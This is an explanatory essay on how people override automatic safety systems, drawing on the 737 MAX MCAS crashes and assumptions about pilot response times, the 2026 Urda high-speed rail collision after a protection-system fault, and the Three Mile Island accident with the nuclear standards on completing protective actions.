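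The force of the air rises with the square of the speed, so it is almost twice as great at 350 knots as at 250. An aircraft with its nose too low tends to speed up, so the trim wheel gets harder to turn the longer the crew wait. Pilots can make it easier to turn by easing off the control column, turning the wheel and then pulling back again. The nose drops each time they ease off, and a crew just after take-off may not have enough height to do this.

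The timing formula used earlier treats system lag as a fixed number, but here the lag grows the longer the crew take to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew have 20 seconds and the stabilizer takes 5 seconds to move back if they act at once. With a fixed lag, they could wait up to 15 seconds. If every second of delay adds half a second of lag, they have to act within 10 seconds. Eventually the wheel will not turn, and the override has no effect however much time is left.

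### Three flights with the same kind of fault

The flight recorders show similar faults and different responses.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading compared with the right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Main override | Electric trim, then cutout | Electric trim, over and over | Electric trim, then cutout |
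| Stabilizer after the last override | Controlled with the hand wheel | Too far nose-down | Too far nose-down |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed about 13 min after take-off | Crashed about 6 min after take-off |

On the first Lion Air flight, the crew countered several automatic movements with electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to cut off the trim motor. Moving them back to normal served as a quick test of the cause, because the problem returned almost immediately. The captain cut off the motor again, and the crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported several of the alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft took off the next day with the same faulty sensor, which a repair shop had calibrated wrongly.

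The crew of Lion Air 610 countered the first two movements, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again. It acted more than 20 times in the last six minutes, about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each movement with electric trim but did not fully undo the last few. By then the captain had handed control to the first officer, who pressed the trim switch more briefly.

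Small shortfalls add up when an override has to be repeated. Suppose each activation lasts 10 seconds and the pilot undoes 9 seconds' worth of it. After 20 activations, the stabilizer is 20 seconds' worth out of position, the same as after two full activations with no counter-trim. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move at that point. Lion Air 610 reached that point more abruptly than the pilot in this example would.

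On Ethiopian 302, the captain undid only part of the first MCAS movement. MCAS then acted again, and the captain fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and soon used them. This stopped MCAS, but the pilots still had to pull hard on the column to stay level. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working.

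About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up electric trim movements, so the cutout switches were probably back in their normal position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Nobody knows why the crew pressed the trim switch so briefly. Holding it should have kept MCAS off and continued to move the stabilizer back, but the two brief presses achieved little and reset MCAS.

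### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing expected pilots to deal with an MCAS failure quickly, so it did not consider the system dangerous enough to need two sensors. Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and worse ratings carry stricter equipment requirements. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that rating did not require a second sensor.

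Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about crews, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve a heavy column, for instance by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, sets out the several official documents that the numbers come from. One US regulation uses a three-second trim movement to test how an aircraft handles when it is out of trim. Under separate guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a failure, allowing at least one second to recognise it and another one to three seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight.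 The longest reaction time plus the one-second minimum makes four seconds.

These delays were instructions for test pilots who know which failure is coming. A group of regulators from the United States and nine other authorities examined how manufacturers used them. According to GAMA, the group observed that manufacturers seemed to assume an ordinary pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The group found no studies to support the figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet* quotes the group as also warning that automation can mask some failures and delay their discovery.

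Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds might be too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one pilot responded to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds with help from the other crew member. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and rated the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the failure quickly enough.

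The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the 10-second result in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. Boeing found no record of sharing them with the FAA, and the former chief engineer of the MAX programme learned of the result only in 2020.

This was one slow response during a tight turn, so it can't show how often airline pilots would be late. But a rough calculation shows why it deserved follow-up. The table uses the lognormal distribution from the earlier invented example, with a sigma of 0.6. The first row uses a median of four seconds, which Boeing considered typical. The second uses a median of 9.5 seconds, the middle of a range that US government researchers later drew from simulator studies of urgent alerts.

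| Median response | Respond within 4 s | Take longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 50% | 6% |
| 9.5 s | 7% | 47% |

Even if four seconds was a fair estimate of the typical pilot's response time, about one pilot in 16 would have responded slowly enough to reach the outcome that Boeing had found catastrophic in its own test.

### The alerts that Boeing's tests left out

To test how pilots would respond, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turning and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, because it was studying how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement regardless of its cause.

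A faulty angle-of-attack sensor affects more than MCAS, because the aircraft's computers also use its data to warn of a stall and to correct the airspeed and altitude readings. On all three flights, the captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft took off, falsely warning of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which set off further alerts. All of this started before the flaps were up, so the crews were already dealing with several apparent problems when MCAS first acted.

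These alerts led to different checklists. The crew who landed safely worked through one for unreliable airspeed, one for disagreeing altitudes and one for a runaway stabilizer. Only the runaway stabilizer checklist contained the step that stopped MCAS. A message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the common cause, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017.

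The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots. It compared the accidents with Air France 447, whose crew also failed to connect a series of messages with their cause and the right procedure. Operators of industrial plants face the same difficulty when many alarms go off in a short time.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement. But MCAS stopped after 10 seconds, or as soon as a pilot trimmed against it, so the problem seemed to go away each time the pilots pressed the trim switch.

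The certification process also made the connection between the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS easy to miss. Certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not require anyone to examine how they affected MCAS. The regulators' group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

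### The defence, and the crews' part in the Ethiopian accident

Boeing defended MCAS on the grounds that pilots were part of the design. At a meeting in November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because a trained pilot was there to deal with a fault. The runaway stabilizer procedure was the same whatever had caused the stabilizer to move, and Boeing's experts had concluded during development that well-understood techniques would be enough. Boeing also considered repeated activation no worse than a single one, which is true only if the pilots fully reverse every movement.

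The FAA largely agreed. Its head of aviation safety told congressional staff that the flight deck's design philosophy relied on pilots intervening. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure, but removed the name MCAS from its draft order. It later explained that the unfamiliar name might have led pilots to troubleshoot MCAS in an emergency instead of stopping the stabilizer. Boeing's review after the first crash and a draft FAA review both found no breach of the regulations.

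The argument about the name has some merit, because a pilot can stop a runaway motor without knowing what is driving it. But a pilot who knew about MCAS would have known that it would activate again after five seconds and that brief presses on the switch made things worse. An official from the pilots' union objected at the November meeting that the Lion Air crew had not even known the system was on their aircraft.

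The procedure worked on the first Lion Air flight, but the crew used the cutout switches only after several activations and had a third pilot in the cockpit, so the flight is weaker support for the defence than it looks. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

The crew of Ethiopian 302 had more information than the Lion Air crews, because the FAA had issued its order four months earlier. The order required pilots to move the cutout switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. It included a note that they could first use electric trim to lighten the column, but it did not require this step or include a warning that the hand wheel might otherwise be too heavy to turn.

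Boeing's chief executive said in April 2019 that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. A US pilots' leader called such criticism inexcusable. Congressional staff concluded that Boeing and the FAA had put too much emphasis on the Lion Air pilots' actions and too little on the design. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the shock of a sudden crisis interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse it.

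The dispute continued after Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. US investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. US and French investigators both objected that Ethiopia had given too little attention to the crew's performance. One criticism was that the pilots had left the engines near take-off power, so the aircraft kept accelerating and the hand wheel became harder and harder to turn.

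Reducing power, trimming fully before using the cutout switches and then leaving them in the cutout position would probably have saved the aircraft. But the crew had to find that sequence while a false stall warning was shaking the control column, and a stall warning gives pilots a reason to keep the power on. They did use the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed. It was reasonable to investigate the crew's mistakes, but the aircraft should not have been certified on the assumption that crews would avoid them.

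### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020. It set a new goal that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system should not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

| | As first delivered | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | One sensor | Both sensors, with safeguards against a false reading |
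| Repetition | Could act again 5 s after the pilots trimmed | Acts once, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Authority | A fixed movement each time, which could add up | Stops while the elevators can still control the nose |
| False commands from a flight computer | The crew had to notice and respond | A monitor compares the two computers and shuts the command down |
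| Alert that the sensors disagree | Worked only with an optional display | Works on every MAX |

Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right. This is enough for MCAS, because it can stay inactive when they disagree, and the aircraft flies safely without it in ordinary conditions. The comparison can still miss a fault that makes both sensors read too high by a similar amount. The two vanes that froze on Lufthansa 1829 gave similar readings, though at an angle too low to have triggered MCAS.

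The limits on repetition and authority protect the aircraft even then. A false activation would push the nose down once, and the pilots could still hold it up with the column while they worked out what was wrong. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. The pilots kept all their overrides and gained much more time to use them.

### A law that may not have taken effect

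In December 2020, Congress responded to the accidents with a law on pilot response times, now section 44743 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*. The FAA may not certify a new or modified airliner with 30 or more seats, or a cargo version of one, unless the manufacturer has shown that it made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on tests, analysis or other technical methods, and take account of scientific consensus.

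The duty begins only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations. The 2020 law required the FAA first to hold an expert review of the assumptions that it and manufacturers make about pilots, and then to issue any regulations it considered necessary to carry out the experts' recommendations. The code gives no date for those regulations, and it remains unclear whether the duty is in force. If the FAA decided that no new regulations were necessary, the duty might never begin.

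Since 27 December 2022, a neighbouring section of the code has barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system helps the crew decide which problem to deal with first. Congress exempted designs whose manufacturers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. It separately required safety enhancements for the MAX, with deadlines that run from the certification of the largest model, the 737-10.

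### Why no single number will do

Even if the duty is in force, a manufacturer cannot look up a realistic response time in a table. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the research for the FAA at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, they found that the more specific a result is, such as a response time in seconds, the less it applies to other situations.

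| Situation | Time |
|---|---|
| An alert that needs immediate action, in simulator studies from the early 1980s | 8–11 s |
| A command to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 1–7 s |
| A similar command after 40 s of warning about the other aircraft | Less than 2 s |
| An autopilot that levels off unexpectedly | 18 s on average |
| A bird strike that disables both engines | 35 s |

The time in the first row is the sum of two to three seconds to notice the alert, five to six to decide and one to two to begin responding. Deciding takes more than half of that time, so the advance warning in the third row probably helps so much because it lets the pilots understand the situation before the command comes.

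The average of 18 seconds makes the pilots' performance look better than it was, because only seven of the 16 worked out what the autopilot was doing. When the experimenters added a cue that pointed out the conflict, all the pilots responded correctly and more quickly. The 35 seconds is an allowance the NTSB made in its investigation of the Hudson River landing, and does not come from a cited experiment.

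Cardosi and colleagues warn that simulator results are a best case. They also consider professional test pilots poor predictors of how ordinary crews will act. So a manufacturer has to test each new function with suitable pilots, in realistic conditions and with all the alerts that a failure would produce. GAMA recommended in 2023 that the industry develop a method for this.

GAMA has since published voluntary guidance on choosing the pilots, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). It recommends airline pilots, including some with close to the minimum experience, because they most closely match the people who will fly the aircraft. It also recommends excluding test pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenarios. Training before the test should not dwell on one failure, because the crews might then expect it.

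The guidance would have ruled out the kind of informed test pilot on whom the four-second figure depends. But it recommends only three to five crews for a certification test, which is enough to reveal a confusing alert or a switch that people cannot find, but too few to show that an override is reliable. Even if all five crews respond in time, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that at least 95% of crews would respond in time, a manufacturer would need to test 59 crews without a failure.

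## The Toledo rail collision of October 2026: people restart trains that the protection had stopped

The 737 MAX crews had to stop an automatic function that was acting on false data. On the Madrid–Seville high-speed railway on 28 October 2026, the automatic protection lost its data and stopped the trains, as it should. The control centre then told one driver to carry on, and that train ran into the back of another near Urda, in the province of Toledo. *One month since the Urda tragedy* (Bustos, 2026) put the death toll at 69 on 28 November, with about 20 people still in hospital.

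The state company Adif manages the track and the control centre at Atocha station in Madrid. The moving train was an AVE, a high-speed service of the state operator Renfe, carrying 386 people. The stationary train belonged to a competitor, Iryo, and carried 152. These figures come from the first note by AITAT, Spain's new independent accident investigator, which Bustos (2026) summarised in *La AITAT detalla el accidente de Urda en su primer informe*.

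### How LZB keeps trains apart

A high-speed train needs at least two kilometres to stop from 200 km/h and four from 300, according to *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026). A driver can rarely see a stationary train that far ahead, so the line uses a system called LZB, from the German for continuous train control.

Trains and computers beside the line exchange messages through a cable between the rails. Each train reports its position, and the computer sends back a target speed and the distance within which the train must reach it. If the track ahead is occupied, the target speed is zero. Equipment on the train calculates the highest speed from which it can still stop in time, and brakes automatically if the driver exceeds it. For a train that brakes at a steady rate a, with distance d left, that speed is

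v = √(2ad)

Stopping from 200 km/h in two kilometres requires decelerating at about 0.77 metres per second squared. At that rate, the limit falls to 141 km/h with one kilometre left and 100 km/h with 500 metres left.

LZB can brake a train without any response from the driver, but it cannot shorten the braking distance. In January 2026, an Iryo train and a Renfe Alvia collided at Adamuz, on the same line. LZB applied the Alvia's emergency brake at 216 km/h as a signal turned red, according to CIAF (2026), the rail accident commission that AITAT later replaced. The Alvia's recorder stopped when the train was travelling at 204 km/h, presumably on impact, and shows no action by the driver.

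LZB is fail-safe in the sense used earlier. If the messages stop, a train no longer has assurance that the track ahead is clear, so it has to stop. The transport minister, Óscar Puente, said the fault at Urda had left trains at "meta cero", a target speed of zero (Diario Sabemos, *Los audios revelan el error humano tras la tragedia de Urda*, 2026).

Traffic can resume under a fallback called BSL, in which drivers obey signals beside the track. The controller's instruction then determines how fast they may go. "Normal" running means driving as fast as the line and the signals allow, while running "on sight" means going slowly enough to stop short of anything visible on the track.

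### From the fault to the collision

*Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (González, 2026) gives the time of the first fault report. The account of the calls comes from leaked recordings described in *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) and *Los audios de la sala de control de Adif recogen la orden* (Barrionuevo, 2026).

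| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Adif learns of a signalling fault at Urda; trains stop | González |
| 8:31 | The AVE driver reports the LZB fault to Atocha | Sáiz-Pardo |
| 8:36 | A controller tells the driver to restart LZB and resume under BSL "at normal speed"; the driver queries this and the controller confirms it | Sáiz-Pardo |
| 8:41 or 8:48 | The Iryo driver reports being stopped at Urda's entry signal | Sáiz-Pardo; Barrionuevo |
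| 8:53 | The AVE hits the back of the Iryo at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h | Bustos |

The time of the Iryo driver's call is uncertain. The text of Sáiz-Pardo's article gives 8:41, but its summary places the call 12 minutes after the AVE received its authorisation. That would be 8:48, the time Barrionuevo gives. There may have been more than one call. The Iryo's recorder shows that its driver tried several times to reach Atocha, according to Telecinco's *La caja negra del Iryo revela que la maquinista intentó contactar* (2026).

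Renfe at first claimed not to know why the Iryo had stayed where it was. In the recorded call, the driver explained that the train prevented her from restarting LZB, as Público reported in *Los audios revelan que la maquinista del Iryo avisó a Atocha* (2026).

### Normal speed or on sight

Nobody seriously disputes that LZB failed, that Atocha authorised the AVE to move, or that the Iryo was stationary when the AVE hit it. The main dispute is about how the controller told the driver to proceed.

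On the day of the crash, El Español's *Adif ordenó al maquinista de Renfe que rebasara el semáforo en rojo* (2026) reported that Adif had told the driver to pass a red signal and run on sight because Adif did not realise that the Iryo train was stationary. If so, the driver should have been going slowly enough to stop, and an impact at 160 km/h or more would suggest that the driver had ignored the instruction.

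The recordings are better evidence, and they support the other account. They contain the order itself and the driver's question about this point. That evening, El Español's *Los audios entre Adif y los maquinistas reflejan el caos* (2026) also reported an order to resume normally. Renfe maintains that its train followed the instructions it was given.

The red signal is harder to explain. The 8:36 order, as Sáiz-Pardo quotes it, does not mention one. If the lineside signals were working, a red signal should have protected the Iryo. The driver may have missed it or had permission to pass it, or it may not have been red.

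AITAT has drawn no final conclusions. *Informe preliminar de la tragedia de Urda* (Rivero, Gómez and Arráez, 2026), from the broadcaster LaSexta, reported that every hypothesis was still open. LaSexta also reported that the AVE's driver had died and that a judge had sealed the case, so the court's evidence is not public. Three days later, a second AITAT report traced the failures that followed the LZB fault but left all the hypotheses open, according to *Qué dice el segundo informe sobre el accidente ferroviario de Urda* (elDiario.es, 2026). *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (El Español, 2026) reported that by 2 December AITAT was sending air and maritime specialists to Urda because its rail branch was short of staff.

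### The order that lifted a correct stop

LZB had stopped every train it could no longer supervise. It stopped the AVE for that reason, not because it had detected the Iryo. In the control room, this probably looked like a computer fault that was holding up traffic. There was a fault, but the stop was also keeping the trains apart. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a comparable mistake in 1979, when they cut back emergency cooling that was working correctly.

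The AVE could restart safely only if somebody replaced the information that LZB no longer provided. The controller could have checked that the track was clear as far as Urda, or told the driver to go slowly enough to stop for anything on the track. According to Sáiz-Pardo, the rules require caution after certain losses of transmission, and the order left this out.

A stationary train with working brakes can wait, so the controller had practically unlimited time before telling the AVE to move. Any pressure to hurry came from the timetable. Sáiz-Pardo reports that the Guardia Civil, the police force handling the case, was investigating whether staff had been under pressure to avoid further delays. The controller hesitated for about five minutes, consulted colleagues and told the driver that they were "getting a bit confused".

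The driver's question, "At normal speed?", was a chance to catch the mistake, but the control room that had issued the order also answered the question, so the answer was not an independent check.

Another driver recognised that an instruction to run at normal speed was incorrect and refused it, Sáiz-Pardo (2026) reported in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*. The control centre accepted the objection, according to El Español's *Los investigadores creen que "la cadena de averías, instrucciones y acciones* (2026). A driver could therefore overrule the centre if they knew the rule well enough to contradict a controller.

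This second case also makes a slip of the tongue less likely, because Atocha gave the wrong instruction to at least two trains. If the other driver objected before 8:36, the centre already knew that "normal" was wrong when it instructed the AVE. If the driver objected later, the centre should then have checked what it had told the AVE.

### The order to stop again

The AVE never received an order to stop, as Euronews reported in *Los audios de Urda revelan que el AVE no recibió la orden* (2026). The next table uses Igea's stopping distances to estimate how late such an order could have come and still stopped the train in time. It assumes that the train would otherwise have kept a constant speed until the impact.

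| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest moment to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km/h | 1 km | 24 s before impact |
| 200 km/h | 2 km | 36 s before impact |
| 250 km/h | 3 km | 43 s before impact |
| 300 km/h | 4 km | 48 s before impact |

If the collision happened at exactly 8:53, the AVE driver, travelling at 200 km/h, had to start braking by about 8:52:24 to stop in time. If the Iryo driver called at 8:48, the controllers had a little over four minutes to recognise the danger, call the AVE and get its driver to brake. If the call came at 8:41, they had more than 11 minutes. Braking with only one kilometre left would still have cut the impact speed from 200 to 141 km/h and halved the energy of the crash.

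Under the timing formula, this override should almost always succeed. It failed because nobody began to respond. According to El Español, nobody realised after the Iryo's last call that the AVE was heading towards it. To see the danger, someone had to know both that the Iryo was still at Urda and that the AVE was on its way there at speed. If different people took the two calls, neither may have known both facts.

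### The alarms and the only barrier

Igea calculates that at least five people at Atocha should have been monitoring the track and the two trains during the 17 minutes after the order to resume, and asks why no alarm went off. The centre may have had no alarm for a train approaching an occupied track under BSL, the alarm may have relied on the equipment that had failed, or staff may have missed it among other alerts. On 31 October, RTVE's *Por qué reanudó la marcha el AVE o el fallo* (2026) still listed the failure of the safety systems among the open questions.

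An alarm would only have been a warning anyway. Puente conceded on the day of the crash that no safety system was in place to prevent a human error, according to El Español.

In 2025, investigators at CIAF warned that human error could cause a collision because a visual check was the "only barrier", and asked for measures to prevent one, as Diario de Navarra reported in *Expertos ferroviarios avisaron del riesgo de choque por fallo humano* (2026).

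An invented example shows how much a second barrier can reduce the risk of a collision. Suppose that a person checking the track overlooks a stationary train once in 1,000 times. If nothing else prevents a collision, one in 1,000 such situations ends in a crash. A separate automatic check that fails once in 100 times reduces this to one in 100,000, provided that the two checks fail independently. Adding more people in the same room may help much less, because they share the same screens and the same misunderstanding.

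### A breach of the rules or a design that allowed it

There is a reasonable case for blaming an individual. The rules called for caution, the controller authorised normal running and then confirmed it, and another driver knew this was wrong. Puente called the decision "inexplicable". The technician who, according to the minister, gave the authorisation made a statement to the Guardia Civil and the accident investigators that afternoon.

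Yet Puente also said that the decision could not be attributed to a single person. In RTVE's *Los controladores de Atocha denuncian saturación en la red del AVE* (2026), the controllers blamed their working conditions, citing a saturated network and too few staff, and criticised the leak of the recordings. They have an obvious interest in blaming their conditions, just as Renfe has an interest in pointing to Adif's instructions.

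Both explanations can be true, since someone can break a rule in a system that makes the breach easy and fatal. LZB could stop a train without human help, but a few words over the radio were enough to send it off again at high speed. A court may need to decide who was at fault, but the design deserves more attention from anyone trying to prevent another crash, because a replacement controller could make the same mistake.

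### Making the restart safer

On 7 November, AITAT recommended running on sight until the relevant procedures were revised, according to RTVE's *El organismo independiente que investiga el accidente de tren en Urda recomienda* (2026). Renfe, Iryo and the drivers' union Semaf had already asked for a 40 km/h limit whenever LZB fails. Qué!'s *Tras el accidente de Urda, Renfe, Iryo y los maquinistas piden* (2026) reported that this limit would have prevented the collision.

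That is plausible, because at the braking rate used above, a train doing 40 km/h stops in about 80 metres. The driver could probably have stopped after seeing the Iryo, even if the controllers had forgotten it was there.

The drawback of running at 40 km/h is delay. Euronews' *Primer informe de Urda* (2026) refers to 63 kilometres without protection. This is probably the length of the affected line rather than the distance the AVE travelled, which would mean it averaged 222 km/h over 17 minutes, more than its estimated speed at impact. Covering 63 kilometres takes about 95 minutes at 40 km/h, compared with 19 at 200 km/h. Controllers and drivers would therefore have a strong incentive to find exceptions.

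A written limit also depends on people remembering it during a confusing fault, and staff at Atocha got the instruction wrong during such a fault. The train's own equipment could enforce the limit after a loss of LZB and lift it only once supervision returned. This hard protection would occasionally delay a train on an empty track. Since a false restriction here mostly wastes time, the case for a hard limit is much stronger than it is for an airliner's nose-down command.

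## Three Mile Island and the rules on when operators may intervene

Like the controller at Atocha, who lifted a stop that was keeping two trains apart, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a working safeguard. On 28 March 1979, they cut back an automatic cooling system that was keeping the reactor's fuel under water. They had more than an hour and a half to restore the flow before the fuel overheated, but nothing in the control room clearly showed that the plant was losing water. Part of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health.

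### Shutting a reactor down and keeping it cool

In a reactor of this type, uranium atoms split and heat water in a closed loop called the primary system. The water is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it stays liquid far above its usual boiling point. It passes its heat to a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives a turbine.

Control rods shut the reactor down in a few seconds by dropping into the core and absorbing the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on producing heat, at first about 6% of full power and still around 1% two hours later. In a reactor the size of Three Mile Island's Unit 2, 1% is about 27 megawatts, enough to boil the water away and melt the fuel. So if the primary system leaks, emergency pumps have to force in more water.

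A false shutdown mostly means the owner loses some electricity production, so there is little reason to let operators interrupt one. Rules for emergency cooling are harder to write because it may have to run for hours and somebody has to decide when to stop it.

### From the stuck valve to the closed one

The times below count from the moment the feedwater stopped, at about 4 a.m.

| Time | Event |
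|---|---|
| 0 | The main feedwater pumps stop, and the turbine shuts down |
| Within 8 s | A relief valve opens to release pressure, and the reactor shuts down automatically |
| About 13 s | The pressure has fallen enough for the valve to close, but it sticks open |
| About 2 min | Emergency cooling starts automatically |
| About 4½ min | The operators stop one emergency pump and throttle the other |
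| 8 min | They discover that closed valves are blocking the backup feedwater, and open them |
| 73 to 100 min | They switch off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 2 h 22 min | They close a backup valve, which stops the leak |

The backup feedwater was blocked because somebody had forgotten to undo a bypass. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, reported that both backup lines were out of service when the main feedwater stopped. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, says this happened because a valve was not reset correctly after a test a few days earlier.

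The decision at four and a half minutes did much more damage. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, from a local watchdog group, estimates that the reactor lost some 32,000 gallons of water in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute and over a third of what its cooling system could hold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the two emergency pumps had been supplying about 1,000 gallons a minute, and that the operators reduced this to less than 100. At full flow, the pumps would have supplied about three times as much water as was lost. TMIA concludes that if the operators had left the pumps on, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the plant's owner.

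### Why less water seemed right

The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water absorbs changes in pressure. If water fills the tank completely, a small change in temperature can make the pressure jump, so operators had learned to avoid filling it.

After the emergency pumps started, the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators took this to mean that the primary system had too much water. In fact, steam was escaping through the open valve at the top of the pressurizer and drawing water up behind it, while the rest of the system emptied. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The NRC explains that the staff judged the vessel's water level from the level in the pressurizer.

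The control panel also indicated that the relief valve had closed, but this showed the operators only that the automatic system had signalled it to close. IChemE points out that the panel had no indicator of the valve's position, and that a command signal is no substitute for one.

The pressure was falling while the water level rose, which did not fit the operators' explanation that the system had too much water, because that should have kept the pressure high. The pipe beyond the relief valve was also hot, but it had been hot for weeks because the valve was leaking slightly. Alarms were going off throughout, as they later did in the 737 MAX.

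The National Academies' account of the accident concludes that the operators did not really understand what went on in a reactor, but accepts that they acted consistently with their training. The second point matters more for judging the design, because operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made the same choice. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open there, and they too cut back emergency cooling when the pressurizer level rose. They recognised the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so the core was unharmed. Two crews had responded to the same misleading level in the same way, which points to their training and instruments more than to individual carelessness.

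In terms of the timing formula, the time available was long and the system lag was short. The operators could restore the flow just by turning a control. The problem was their response time, because they did not start responding to the leak until they knew about it.

### Protective actions that run to completion

The main American rule against operators interrupting safety systems is older than the Three Mile Island accident. In June 1971, IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, approved IEEE 279, a standard for reactor protection systems. It required that a protective action, once started, go to completion. In October 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, advised that actions started by hand should also run to completion (AEC, 1973). It also advised that one manual command should start everything the automatic system would have started,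 including supporting equipment, so that an operator in a hurry would not leave part of it out.

A broader standard, IEEE 603, followed in 1977, also before the accident, as the *Trial-Use Standard Criteria for Safety Systems for Nuclear Power Generating Stations*. It requires a deliberate operator action to return a safety system to normal after it has started, so that an emergency pump doesn't stop just because the reading that started it has briefly recovered.

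Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, recounts that engineers voting on the 1980 edition of the standard asked whether its requirement for deliberate action prevented a system from ending a protective action automatically, and that the committee changed the standard to clarify this. The answer matters for equipment such as a backup feedwater pump, which may need to stop when a steam generator is full and start again when the level drops. A rule that kept the pump running until somebody pressed reset would flood the generator.

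US regulations cite the edition of Std. 603 published by IEEE (1991). The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to check for "seal-in", a circuit that holds a command on after the signal that triggered it has gone. A designer may add a delay, or have the system first confirm that the command is valid, as long as the system still responds quickly enough. This can keep a short spike of false data, like those on Qantas 72, from locking in an unwanted action.

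According to the NRC, US regulations require applications filed since 13 May 1999 to meet the 1991 edition. Plants with construction permits from 1971 onwards can meet the older IEEE 279 instead, and those with earlier permits can keep to the terms of their original licence.

The completion rule would probably not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The pumps had started and were delivering water when the operators deliberately cut them back, which the American standards do not prohibit.

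The accident did produce a narrower rule. In April 1979, the NRC told plants of the same design to leave emergency injection running for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over. The temperature margin replaced the misleading pressurizer level as a better test of whether the core had enough water. An operator following the rule would have kept the pumps running without knowing that a valve was stuck.

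### Bypasses, and protections that give way

Operators sometimes have good reason to prevent a protection from starting. During reactor startup, for instance, the pressure is low because operators have not yet raised it, and a protection against low pressure would respond as if there were a leak. Engineers therefore provide an operating bypass, which the NRC allows the operator to use to prevent an unnecessary protective action. The bypass must end automatically when conditions change, without any action by the operator, in case the operator forgets to remove it. Forgotten bypasses are also a familiar problem in fuel depots and chemical plants.

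A maintenance bypass works differently. It takes equipment out of service for testing or repair, and plants control it with operating limits and procedures. The closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island are an example of those controls failing.

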